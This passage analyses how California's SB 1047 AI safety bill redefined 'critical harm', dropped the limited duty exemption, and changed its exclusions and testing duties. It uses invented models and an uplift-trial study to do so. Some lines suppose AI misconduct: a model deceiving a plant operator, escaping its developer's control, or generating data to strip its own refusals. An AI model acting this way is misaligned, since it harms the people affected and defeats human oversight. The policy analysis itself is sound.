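The Assembly committee's analysis acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless" and that testing them rigorously might make no sense in five years. The committee's solution was to let the Frontier Model Division raise or lower the computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. In effect, this replaced decisions about individual models with decisions about whole classes of them. A harmless covered model could not have been exempted before 2027, and after that only if the Division raised the threshold above the amount of computing used to train it.

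### What abolition cost

Some of the bill's supporters criticized the change, arguing that it made compliance notably more expensive without, as far as they could tell, making anyone safer. A developer could still base its protocol on the argument that its model was too weak to cause a critical harm. But it would have to keep up the rest of the paperwork, and a company well behind the frontier could no longer avoid that paperwork by pointing to a stronger model that someone had already cleared.

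The extra cost would have continued for as long as the model was in use. Under the exemption, a developer would have filed its test results once. Under the June amendments, it would have had to review its protocol and certify its compliance every year, and from 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. The August version kept much of this. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* lists a published safety plan, published test results and a yearly audit among the duties of every company that trained a covered model.

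The committee thought these duties "not onerous", noting that they applied only to models costing more than $100 million in computing power and resembled what the largest developers already claimed to do. These points show that the developers could afford the duties, but not what the public would gain from applying them to a harmless model.

Any gain from ending the exemption would have come from models that their developers wrongly believed to be harmless. Under the exemption, if a test missed a dangerous ability, the developer could also skip the protections that might have limited the damage. After June, that developer would still have had secured weights, a means of shutdown and a plan it had to review each year. The supporters' claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. They were probably right about a model like the weather example, which plainly could not help with a weapon or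 a cyberattack. For a general model just below the danger line, the extra duties would have added some safety, and how much depends on how often capability tests fail. The committee did not mention the possibility of failed tests in its arguments for ending the exemption.

### Would the exemption have worked with "critical harm"?

The Legislature could have kept the exemption when it changed the wording. It could have exempted a covered model if the developer had reasonable assurance that the model was not capable of causing or enabling a critical harm and would not come close to being capable of it, with the same allowance for later modifications. The rest of the exemption did not depend on the old term, so the comparison with a weaker model, the tests after training and the 30-day rule could all have stayed.

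The June amendments required developers to make most of the finding that such an exemption would have needed. Before using or releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm". A finding that it was not did not exempt the developer from the protocol and annual certification requirements.

Hazardous capability counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The June definition of critical harm replaced that condition with a narrower exception for publicly accessible information. An exemption rewritten to use critical harm would therefore have been harder to obtain for some models, unless the Legislature had written the old condition into it.

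The committee's analysis also treated the two amendments as separate decisions. It presented the new wording as a way to simplify the bill's language, and it justified abolishing the exemption by citing the catch-22 and the inherent risk of large models. Both arguments for abolition would have applied equally if the bill had kept the term "hazardous capability". The only direct link in the June 5 text was that its definition of hazardous capability mentioned the exemption. Abolishing the exemption would therefore have meant amending that definition, but the bill could have adopted "critical harm" and kept the exemption.

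## The June rewrite around critical harm

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the June 18 hearing, set out eleven groups of amendments. One group, headed "Reframing the bill", replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. The committee criticized the two overlapping terms and wrote that its amendments would simplify the language by "couching everything in terms of a covered model's capability to cause or enable" critical harms.

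The sentence announcing the end of "hazardous capability" therefore still described the danger as a capability. The committee treated the new term as a cleanup of wording, and did not argue that capabilities were the wrong thing to regulate or too hard to test. It also recorded Senator Wiener's promise to keep adjusting the terminology "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, and the first one he named, according to the transcript published by CalMatters, was the removal of the limited duty exemption.

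The committee also changed the list of harms, however, and gave no reasons for most of those changes.

### The old and new definitions

Up to June 5, the main definition covered a model's capability "to be used to enable" a listed harm. The June 20 text instead defined critical harm as any listed harm "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative".

The rewrite changed the definition from a description of a model to a description of an event. A model could pose a risk of critical harm under the new wording, but no critical harm had occurred until people had died or property had been lost. The rewrite also added "cause" alongside "enable", which suited the item on models that act on their own. The new definition named derivatives too, so it expressly covered harm done by a customer's lightly fine-tuned copy.

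It also meant that a nerve-gas attack carried out without AI no longer counted as a critical harm, because the definition now required a model to have played a part. The duties still referred to "causing or enabling a critical harm", so the bill stated the connection between model and harm twice.

The June rewrite dropped the comparison with a world without the model and used a narrower exclusion for public information instead. It also removed the rule on modification by outside experts, but a developer's protocol still had to cover later modifications.

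The list of harms changed in June and again before the bill reached the governor:

| Harm | June 5 | June 20 | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | Same | Same |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Same scale, but a model must conduct the attack or give "precise instructions" for it |
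| A model acting on its own | $500 million of damage, from conduct that would violate the Penal Code and that injures someone or takes or harms property | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, from conduct that would be a serious or violent felony | Same scale, from conduct under limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Anything else of comparable severity | Grave threats | Grave harms | Same |

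### Deaths as well as dollars

Until June, a cyberattack on hospitals that killed many people but did less than $500 million of damage could qualify only under the open-ended last item. The committee added "mass casualties" as an alternative to the damage threshold in the cyberattack item, so such an attack now qualified directly. It made the same addition to the item on autonomous models.

Because the addition was an alternative to the damage threshold, it could only widen the list. It also made the list a little easier to apply, since a developer considering an attack on a water system no longer had to estimate the damage in dollars if it could already see that many people would die.

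The Legislature could have made this change and kept the term "hazardous capability." If it had added "mass casualties" to the list of harms under that term, a model able to help with the hospital attack would have met the definition, provided the attack was much harder without such a model.

### Serious and violent felonies

The June 20 text also narrowed the item on autonomous conduct. Earlier versions counted conduct that would violate any part of the Penal Code, including many minor offenses. The new text counted only conduct that would be "a serious or violent felony". California law's lists of those felonies include murder, robbery and arson, but not embezzlement, most fraud or ordinary computer intrusion.

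A company might let a covered model run its payments unsupervised, and the model might move $600 million of customers' money into its own accounts. Under the June 5 text, that was a listed harm because a human who did it on purpose would be guilty of theft. Under the June 20 text, it no longer met the autonomous item, since theft without force or threats is on neither list. A prosecutor would have had to argue that it was a grave harm to public safety and security, which is a strained description of bank fraud.

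The narrower wording answered one worry about the June 5 text, that almost any act is a crime if the person doing it has the right intention, but mainly for property damage. The worry remained where people died, because the text still assumed a human "with the requisite mental state", and nearly any act that kills someone is murder if the person meant to kill.

The last item changed by one word, from "threats" to "harms". A pathogen that someone had made with a model's help and stored in a freezer would be a grave threat to public safety, but under the new wording it would not yet be a critical harm, because nobody had been hurt. This changed little for developers, since their duties concerned risk. A developer that expected its model to help make such a pathogen would have had to act under either word.

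### How the list reached its final form

The Legislature rewrote the items on cyberattacks and autonomous models again during the summer. The enrolled text required a cyberattack to involve "a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," the attack. In the item on autonomous models, it replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the serious and violent felonies with crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence".

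None of this wording was in the amendments that the committee approved on June 18, and all of it was in the August 22 version, which LegiPlex shows alongside the enrolled one. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, published an article, *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, that describes a bill with precise instructions, limited oversight and the three mental states. The article has yearly audits starting in 2028, but the August 22 text started them in 2026, so the article describes an earlier version. The phrases were therefore in the bill by August 19 at the latest.

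The new wording for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct more likely dates from July 3 than from August. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* goes through the August changes topic by topic, including "materially enabled" and the public-information exclusion, but mentions no new wording for either subject. The July 3 version came a day after the Assembly Judiciary Committee voted to pass the bill "as amended", according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

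The words "conducting, or" were probably added last, on August 22. ASIS International mentions only a model that provides instructions, and so does *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text. Both are paraphrases, and the summary also leaves mass casualties out of the same item, so they are weaker evidence. The addition does make sense as a repair, because without it the cyberattack item would not have covered a model that broke into a power company by itself, without instructing anyone.

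The August overview announced the addition of "materially," so the word entered the bill with the August 19 version. It limited "enabled" to cases in which the model made a real contribution. The drafters missed the provision on testing, which in the enrolled bill still refers to a risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. This hardly matters, because the definition of critical harm already contains "materially."

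### What the final wording covered

The phrase "precise instructions" in the final text narrowed the cyberattack item considerably. Under the June text, a model that taught an attacker how water plants are usually controlled could have counted as enabling the attack that followed, but such general teaching was no longer enough after the change.

The bill did not define "precise", but a developer would have had a weak argument that working malware is a tool and not an instruction. A program is about as precise a set of instructions as anyone can write, and the bill's last sections directed courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes".

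The new wording widened the item on autonomous models again. "Limited" oversight is a matter of degree, so the item could now cover a model whose operator checked its log once a day, which the earlier word "autonomously" might not have. The final text also counted soliciting a crime or aiding and abetting one. By August it was fairly clear that the item covered a model that lied to a plant operator to get a switch thrown, which had been doubtful in the spring because a human took the last step.

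Theft was covered again too, because it requires intent. The model that took $600 million from customers' accounts was outside the autonomous item for between thirteen days and two months, depending on whether the Legislature made the change on July 3 or August 19. Crimes that require no fault, or only ordinary carelessness, remained excluded.

The June text treated a model's conduct as if a human had done it "with the requisite mental state", so nobody had to ask what the model intended. The final text reopened that question. It covered conduct that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, but didn't say what to assume about the human's mental state. A court could have assumed the necessary mental state, as before, or looked for something like intent or gross negligence in the model's behavior, which would have been much harder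 to prove. The first reading fits the bill's purpose better, because the second would exclude enormous damage caused by a plain malfunction.

The final item also required conduct that resulted in "death, great bodily injury, property damage, or property loss". This restored a condition from June 5 in a stricter form, since "great bodily injury" in California law means a significant or substantial injury. The condition would rarely have affected the outcome of a case, because the same item already required mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

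### Where capability survived

The committee had to replace "hazardous capability" in every provision that used it. The replacements show what the drafters took the old term to mean.

| Provision | June 5 | June 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | No model with a hazardous capability, or safeguards that prevent critical harms from one | No model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm" |
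| Yearly certification | Hazardous capabilities the model has or may have | Critical harms the model "may reasonably cause or enable" |
| Advice for open-source developers | Models that "do not have hazardous capabilities" | Models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms" |
| Setting the computing threshold | Models identified as "having hazardous capabilities" | Models identified as "reasonably likely to cause or enable" a critical harm |
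| Safety incidents | Unauthorized use of a hazardous capability | Unauthorized use of a covered model |

The drafters replaced "hazardous capability" with wording about ability in the advice for open-source developers, and with wording about likelihood in the provision on the computing threshold. These differ when a dangerous model has good safeguards, which reduce the likelihood of harm but leave the ability intact. The drafters would probably not have used both in the same set of amendments if they had meant to move the bill from one idea to the other. The mixture supports the committee's own account that it was simplifying the language.

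The word "capable" also survived in the central duty before release, which required a developer to assess whether its model was "reasonably capable of causing a critical harm". The June text left out "enabling", so on a literal reading a developer could have skipped assessing whether its model would help a terrorist, since a model that gives advice does not cause the attack. The enrolled text changed the wording to "causing or materially enabling".

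Lawyers still described the bill in terms of capability after it passed. The legal blog Inside Global Tech wrote that it would address models "technically capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harms.

### From "refrain" to "can" to "will"

Until June, the bill required a developer to "refrain from" releasing a covered model that had no exemption if there was still an unreasonable risk that an individual could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that this wording banned release. It quoted Merriam-Webster, which defines "refrain" partly as keeping oneself from following a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably required a developer only to "try their best" not to release the model.

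This reading was unlikely, because the provision began with "shall", and an order to refrain from something is ordinarily an order not to do it. Still, the committee replaced it with plainer wording, under which a developer "shall not" use or release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable a critical harm". The new wording also left out the reference to an individual, so the condition for release now covered a model that might do harm by itself.

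The word "can" in the June text caused a new difficulty. The risk that a model *will* cause harm depends on its safeguards, its users and the odds of an attack, but the risk that it *can* cause harm is, read literally, only uncertainty about what it is able to do. If tests proved that a model could help make a weapon, that risk would be 100 percent, however well its developer guarded the model. On that reading, the June text would have kept such a model off the market permanently, while the February text would have allowed its release with adequate safeguards.

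The committee almost certainly did not intend this. The same amendments required safeguards before release, which would have been pointless if no safeguard could make a dangerous model lawful to release. A court could have avoided the result by asking what the model can do as released, with its protections in place. By August 22 the Legislature had changed "can" to "will", which removed the problem. That change did more than the June rewrite to move the release ban from capability to expected harm.

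### Two models under both definitions

Two invented models, Cedar and Elm, test the view that nothing of substance changed. Both are large enough for the bill to cover.

Cedar can correct the mistakes that would stop an amateur from making a biological weapon. Its developer keeps the weights on secured machines, checks who its customers are, blocks dangerous requests and watches for attempts to get around the blocks. Nobody has found a way past these safeguards.

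Under the June 5 text, Cedar had a hazardous capability despite its safeguards, but its developer could rely on those safeguards to release it. The enrolled text no longer used the hazardous capability test. The developer would have had to report that Cedar was reasonably capable of materially enabling a critical harm, keep its safeguards in place, and release the model only if the remaining risk was reasonable. The label changed but the developer's work was nearly the same, so the committee's word "simplify" is accurate for Cedar.

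Elm's developer spent more than $100 million on training and got a mediocre model with no useful knowledge of weapons. The company still sells it as a controller for regional power grids and lets it open and close breakers without human supervision. One winter night it misreads a sensor and causes a week-long blackout in several cities that kills hundreds of people.

Before the rewrite, Elm probably had no hazardous capability, because the blackout would not have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. A much smaller model, or a faulty script connected to the same breakers, could have caused it. The company could have claimed the exemption, and the bill's release condition would not have applied.

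Under the bill as amended on June 20, the deaths were a critical harm because a model acting autonomously had caused mass casualties, and a human who cut the power intending to kill would have committed murder. They were also a critical harm under the final text. The company therefore should not have put Elm in charge of the grid if the risk of such a failure was unreasonable. The risk was unreasonable because nobody was watching the breakers.

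Elm's case changed in substance mainly because the committee removed the comparison with a world without the model. If the Legislature had kept the term "hazardous capability" and deleted only that comparison, Elm would have counted as having such a capability, since it could be used to black out a region, and it would have lost its claim to the exemption.

The new term did make one difference of its own, by tying risk to how a model was used. The old definition counted what a model could do once someone had connected it to tools, so without the comparison, Elm would have had a hazardous capability even if its developer had used it only to write advertising. Under the critical-harm wording, Elm posed no serious risk when it wrote advertisements, and a serious risk came from the company's careless choice of use.

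### Vague at the edges

The June rewrite made the bill depend more heavily on the phrase "mass casualties," which it never defined. The phrase appeared in one of the four items in February and in three of them from June. The enrolled bill set no minimum number and did not specify whether casualties included the injured, as they do in ordinary use, or only the dead. An attack that killed ten people and injured three hundred might or might not have counted.

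The open-ended last item raised a similar problem. A developer can design a test for help with nerve agents but not for "other grave harms". The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had told the committee that the bill contained "various vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible, requirements". They were objecting to the duties as a whole, but the complaint fits this item too.

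The committee's general reply was that the bill would prohibit the use of models "only in extreme cases" of mass casualties or massive economic damage. The text partly supports this, because the last item covered only harms comparable in severity to the other three. That sets a minimum severity but doesn't specify what kind of harm a developer should look for. The reply is stronger for "mass casualties", because a company that finds its model can help make a biological weapon doesn't need to know in practice whether the line is thirty deaths or three hundred.

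Other critics thought the definition too narrow. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quoted the objection that the bill concentrated on large-scale disasters while "largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The definition did have that focus, but a bill that selected models by computing power would have been poorly suited to preventing those other harms, since much smaller models can produce deepfakes and discriminatory decisions.

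California's later law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is more exact. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with one of the four kinds of weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with "no meaningful human oversight", or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The list has no open-ended item. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, and the Legislature folded that definition into "catastrophic risk", much as it had folded "hazardous capability" into "critical harm" in June 2024. Large developers must still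 publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, kept the term "critical harm" and set it at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also kept SB 1047's test of a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

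## Comparing the model with a world without it

Under the February definition of hazardous capability, a listed harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Legislature dropped this comparison on June 20 and by August 22 had replaced it with three exclusions and the word "materially".

### A baseline with no covered models

The bill's February text measured how much harder a harm would be to cause without "a covered model", rather than without "the covered model". Suppose two companies had each trained a model that made the same biological attack much easier. If the text had said "the covered model", each company could have argued that removing its own model would change nothing because the attacker would use the other, and neither model would have met the definition. Under the actual wording, a court would have imagined both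 models gone, so a company could not have defended its model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one.

The baseline also did not change as dangerous models spread. A company releasing the tenth model able to help with a weapon would have faced the same comparison as the company that released the first. This was strict on the tenth company, whose release might add very little danger. But a rule that excused the tenth company would also have excused the second, whose release might add considerable danger, for instance if the first company guarded its model well.

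Everything except covered models stayed in the comparison, including textbooks, search engines, hired experts and smaller AI models. The smaller models made little difference until the bill's June 5 version, which stopped covering cheaper models that performed as well as the largest ones. A developer could then have pointed to a rival model that gave an attacker the same help but had cost only $60 million in computing power. That version also let developers count exempt covered models in the baseline.

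The bill never defined "significantly" or what made a harm difficult. A model might raise an attacker's chance of success, cut the work from two years to six months without changing that chance, or replace a specialist the attacker could not afford to hire. All of these make an attack less difficult in an ordinary sense.

### The robot and the knife

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the comparison exempted too many harms. Its June 18 analysis gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The committee wrote that the bill might not cover the robot because its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". The bill's author and sponsors said they meant the comparison to apply only to information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online.

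The example is a poor one because a robot that stabbed several people would have done far too little harm to fall under the June 5 text anyway. A fleet of robots that stabbed thousands might have qualified, but one person with a knife cannot do that, so the comparison would not have excused the fleet's maker.

The committee was also wrong to compare the robot with a person with a knife. The listed harm was damage by an AI model acting autonomously, which a person does not cause. The imagined world lacked only covered models, so the committee should have compared the robot with one running on a smaller model.

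By that comparison, the committee's worry was justified. If a cheap model could have steered the robots equally well, the harm was no harder to cause without a covered model, so the definition did not apply. Elm, the mediocre model that blacked out several cities while running a power grid, fell outside the June 5 definition for the same reason. A model acting on its own need not be unusually capable to do damage, and often does it because someone gave it too much control. The word "difficult" also fits such accidents badly, since they happen without anyone trying to cause harm.

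The committee could have fixed this by limiting the comparison to the help a model gives people, but it chose a rule about information instead.

### From difficulty to public information

The June 20 text excluded harms that came from information a covered model had given out, if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". The exclusion covered only information a model provided, so it did not protect the developer of a model that acted by itself, such as Elm.

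The new rule also replaced a test of difficulty with a test of availability. The two tests can give different results when information is public but hard to use. For example, a model might take an afternoon to collect, translate and explain a method for making a toxin that was scattered across forty papers in three languages. This would make an attack much easier, even though every fact in the model's answer was already public. The developer could have claimed the exclusion on that ground, and the Attorney General could have replied that nobody had published the assembled method. The June wording gave a court little help in deciding between them.

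The amendment probably also shifted the burden of proof. When the comparison was part of the definition, the Attorney General would have had to show that the harm was harder to cause without a covered model. The amendment made the comparison an exclusion, and a party that relies on an exclusion ordinarily has to prove that it applies.

The committee called its solution "imperfect". It worried that advanced AI would in effect get some of the protections that Section 230, a federal law, gives websites for what their users post. It also admitted that the exclusion did not address information that had reached the internet from another advanced AI. Senator Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

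The admitted gap for AI-written information undid the February rule about rivals. Suppose one company's model gives a user a working method for a weapon, and the user posts it on a forum. The method is then publicly accessible, so the next company whose model gives the same answer can claim the exclusion. The first company might also claim it for its own model's later answers.

### An ordinary person and other sources

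SB 1047's enrolled text excluded information only if it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model" or a derivative of one.

The wording about other sources addresses the committee's point about AI-written information. A developer could no longer defend its model by showing that a rival's covered model gives the same answer, so for information the enrolled bill had returned to the February baseline. The forum post is a harder case because, read literally, a forum is not a covered model, and a developer could argue that an ordinary person can find the method there. The better reading is that the post still counts as coming from the model that produced it, since the committee had already noted this gap and the bill directed courts to construe it liberally. It could still be hard to prove that a model wrote an anonymous post.

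Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the ordinary-person test would no longer exclude information that only people with highly specialized skills could reach. Using a model for "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make and release a bioweapon would therefore count as a critical harm. The bill's wording is less clear than this example. An ordinary person can often download a virology paper without understanding it, so Calvin's result follows only if "accessible" means something close to "usable". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable" as an example of information that stayed excluded.

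The ordinary-person test entered the bill on August 19, in the version that made the amendments Calvin described. He did not list the words about other sources, so they may date from the July 3 version, the first after Wiener's promise. They were in the bill by August 22, according to the text on LegiPlex.

| Version | What the comparison turned on | What a developer could point to |
|---|---|---|
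| February 7 to May 16 | How difficult the harm would be to cause | Anything except covered models |
| June 5 | Same | Anything except covered models without an exemption |
| June 20 | Whether the information was public | Any public source, including text that another AI had written |
| August 22 and enrolled | Whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information | Any public source except covered models and their derivatives |

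The bill still counted AI models below its thresholds as other sources, so the exclusion would have widened as computing became cheaper. California's 2025 law, SB 53, has a narrower exclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as covering information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, a term that includes general-purpose models well below the frontier. The similar-form requirement also handles the forty papers better than the ordinary-person test, since scattered facts are not in the same form as a finished method.

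### "Materially" and the two other exclusions

After the bill dropped its general comparison with a world without the model, a model that gave an attacker a small amount of unpublished help might have counted as having "enabled" the harm. The August amendments restored part of the comparison.

thezvi read "materially", added before "enabled" on August 19, as requiring help that was "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome", meaning that things would probably have gone differently without it, and thought that courts would have read "enabled" that way regardless. The word did not apply to harms that a model "caused", so the makers of the robots and of Elm gained nothing from it. The enrolled bill thus compared a model with its absence when the model had helped a person, and hardly at all when the model had acted by itself. That is close to what the author and sponsors had told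 the committee they wanted in June.

The definition also excluded harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the other software's ability" to cause or materially enable them. Suppose criminals shut down hospitals with a hacking program that uses a covered model only to translate its ransom notes. The program would have worked just as well without the model, so the harm falls outside the definition. Elm's developer might have tried the same argument, since the grid's control software could always open the breakers. A court should have rejected it, because the software opened them only on Elm's command. The Legislature added this exclusion between June 20 and August 22.

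The third exclusion, from August 19, removed harms not caused or materially enabled by the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. It would have excluded almost nothing without a comparison to a world without the model, since a model can do no harm unless its developer has created it. Calvin's overview made that comparison, saying that the original developer had not materially enabled the harm if a criminal turned a safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. Calvin presented this as the existing rule of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", meaning an act without which the harm would not have happened.

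Under a but-for test, a developer could have argued that the harm would have happened anyway because the attacker might equally have used another company's covered model. The February wording had blocked that argument by assuming a world without any covered models. The enrolled bill's exclusion for public information still blocked it, but the exclusion based on the developer's own acts contained no similar wording.

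A court could have rejected the argument. A shop that sells a murderer a gun has contributed to the murder even if he could have bought one next door. Calvin's example would also cover far fewer cases than the availability of a rival's model, because few criminals can build a capable model from scratch. Still, developers had a better case on this point in August than in February.

### One attack under three wordings

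No version of the bill set a number for how much likelier, cheaper or faster an attack had to become before the difference counted as significant or the help counted as material.

Suppose a small team without specialist training wants to make a weapon that would cause mass casualties. The team has a 1 in 100 chance of success using public sources and AI models too small for the bill to cover, and a 1 in 20 chance with a covered model called Maple.

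Under the February wording, Maple probably had a hazardous capability, because a hundred such teams could expect one success without it and five with it. The definition depended on how much more difficult the attack would be without the model, so the developer could not rebut this by pointing out that 95 teams in 100 fail even with Maple's help. The result would be the same if a rival's covered model also gave a 1 in 20 chance, because the comparison removed that model too.

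Under the June 20 wording, the outcome depended on where Maple's advantage came from and hardly at all on the two probabilities. If Maple collected and explained published facts, the developer had a good claim to the exclusion, even though the attack had become five times as likely to succeed. If Maple diagnosed mistakes in the team's own experiments, the exclusion did not apply, because that advice appeared in no public source. This would have been true even if the advice had raised the team's chance of success only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 90, and the developer would have had to argue that such a small risk was not unreasonable.

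Under the enrolled wording, the probabilities matter again. The team consists of ordinary people, and its poor results with public sources suggest that they could not reasonably get from those sources what Maple gave them. The results don't prove this, because the team might have failed for lack of equipment. If the exclusion does not apply, the next question is whether Maple materially enabled a successful attack.

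A short calculation helps here. Assume that Maple never spoils an attempt that would have worked without it. Of every five attacks that succeed with Maple, one would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that Maple made the difference in a given attack is:

1 − (0.01 ÷ 0.05) = 0.8

Civil courts generally decide disputed facts by asking what is more likely than not, and 80 percent is well above half. On this reasoning, the dividing line is a doubling of the chance, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. That threshold follows from the ordinary civil standard of proof and does not appear in the bill. A court would also have looked at evidence about the particular attack, such as the team's conversations with Maple.

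If an equally helpful rival model is on the market, the team's chance without Maple rises to 1 in 20, and the same formula gives zero. A developer relying on a strict but-for test would then have had a defense that the February text ruled out.

### Measuring the difference with uplift trials

Figures like 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 are hard to obtain. Researchers try to estimate them with an uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform with a model than without it. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, only one of which may use the model, and give both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for part of a dangerous one. Testing the model alone shows what it can do, but not how well a person can carry out its advice.

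*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted real laboratory work, either with the internet alone or with large language models as well. Together, the tasks modeled the steps of viral reverse genetics, a technique for producing a virus from a copy of its genetic material.

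Few people in either group finished, about four (5.2 percent) with the language models and five (6.6 percent) with the internet alone. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 times in 100. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have lowered a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

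A trial of Maple would have to be larger still. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 takes about 280 teams in each group, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. With 77 teams in each group, researchers could expect about one success without Maple and four with it, and luck could easily produce that difference. A company could use an easier task, on which more people succeed, but would then have to argue that help with the easy task carries over to the hard one.

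The bill's wording would also have changed the design of a trial comparing people with and without the model. Under the February text, the comparison group could have used any tool except a covered model, and the June 5 text would have allowed exempt covered models too. Under the June 20 text, a careful search of the published literature would have been better evidence than a trial, because the participants' success no longer mattered. The enrolled text made a trial with ordinary volunteers useful again. Their results with public sources would help show what an ordinary person can reasonably get, and the gap between the groups would help show whether the model's help is material.

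The other obstacle is how long such tests take. The models that Hong and colleagues tested in the summer of 2025 were no longer the strongest available when the results appeared in 2026. To get this kind of evidence before a release, a developer would have had to hold back a finished model for months while volunteers worked with it.

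## What developers had to test

SB 1047 specified what a developer's tests had to establish, but not which tests to run. The Legislature changed that standard in June 2024 and again in August. Under the February version, the tests had to rule out a hazardous capability. Under the enrolled bill, the developer had to take reasonable care to evaluate a risk, and could count its own safeguards when doing so.

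Both standards were part of the safety and security protocol that developers would have adopted before training. Developers would have designed, run and graded the tests themselves. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* describes the bill's precautions as applying to models "self-assessed to be risky".

### Excluding a capability

SB 1047's February text required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be enough to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, or anything close to one. Before the model existed, the company would have had to write down both how it would test the model, for example on its knowledge of pathogens, and what result would clear it.

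The protocol had to describe:

- how the testing incorporated fine-tuning and other modifications by outside experts who were trying to demonstrate dangerous abilities;
- how it allowed for the possibility of later modifications;
- how it incorporated a reasonable margin for safety;
- the procedure itself, in enough detail for third parties to replicate it.

The requirements on outside experts and later modifications overlap, but neither covers everything the other does. Outside experts can show what a model does with the tools available on the day of the test. The company also had to allow for a customer connecting the model to better tools a year later.

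The margin for safety allowed for errors in the tests, since a model that scored just below the danger level might have scored above it with better testers. The bill did not specify how wide the margin had to be.

Developers without an exemption also had to implement all "covered guidance", which included testing procedures that developers of comparable models used. If one company started testing whether its model could find flaws in power-grid software, its competitors might have had to do the same. This would have raised the standard of testing as the most careful companies improved their tests, but it could also have forced companies to copy tests they thought were poor.

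### Two routes, with tests for only one

Under the February version of SB 1047, a developer's protocol could rely either on the model not having a hazardous capability or on safeguards that would prevent such a capability from causing critical harms.

Developers could also combine the two routes, because they needed assurance only that "either of the following will apply". A company might estimate a 1 in 10 chance that its planned model will have a hazardous capability, and a 1 in 10 chance that its safeguards would fail to contain one. Neither figure is reassuring alone, but if the two are independent, the chance that the model has a hazardous capability and the safeguards fail to contain it is 1 in 100. The company could argue that this met the standard.

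The testing clause was narrower. Whichever route a developer took, the clause required tests that could rule out a hazardous capability, but no tests of the safeguards. A company that expected its model to be dangerous, and so relied on safeguards, therefore had to name tests it expected the model to fail.

The drafters wrote the clause this way because the same tests decided, after training, whether the model qualified for the exemption. In practice, a company relying on safeguards would still have had to attack them itself, since it could hardly give reasonable assurance about them otherwise. It would also have had to assess, in its yearly certification, the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient.

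### One judgment of risk

The June amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection merged the two routes. The protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. A developer could meet this standard with either a model that had no dangerous abilities or a dangerous model behind strong safeguards.

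The February protocol already accepted either argument, so the merger changed the protocol's overall aim less than it changed the tests. The tests now had to show that the risk was acceptable, which made evidence about safeguards relevant to the testing clause for the first time. The developer still had to name the tests and the passing results before training.

The June text did not specify whether testers should run the model with its safeguards on. But the protocol had to describe how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modification, which included removing safeguards, so testing only the protected version and reporting that it gave no dangerous help would not have been enough.

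The committee kept a clause that was in the June 5 version but not in the February text. It required the developer to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or create another covered model. For example, a model might write training examples that remove its own refusals, or do much of the engineering for a new large model. In the committee's marked-up text, this clause still ends with "may generate hazardous capabilities", although the same amendments delete the definition of that term. The enrolled bill corrected the clause to refer to critical harm.

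### From named tests to a procedure

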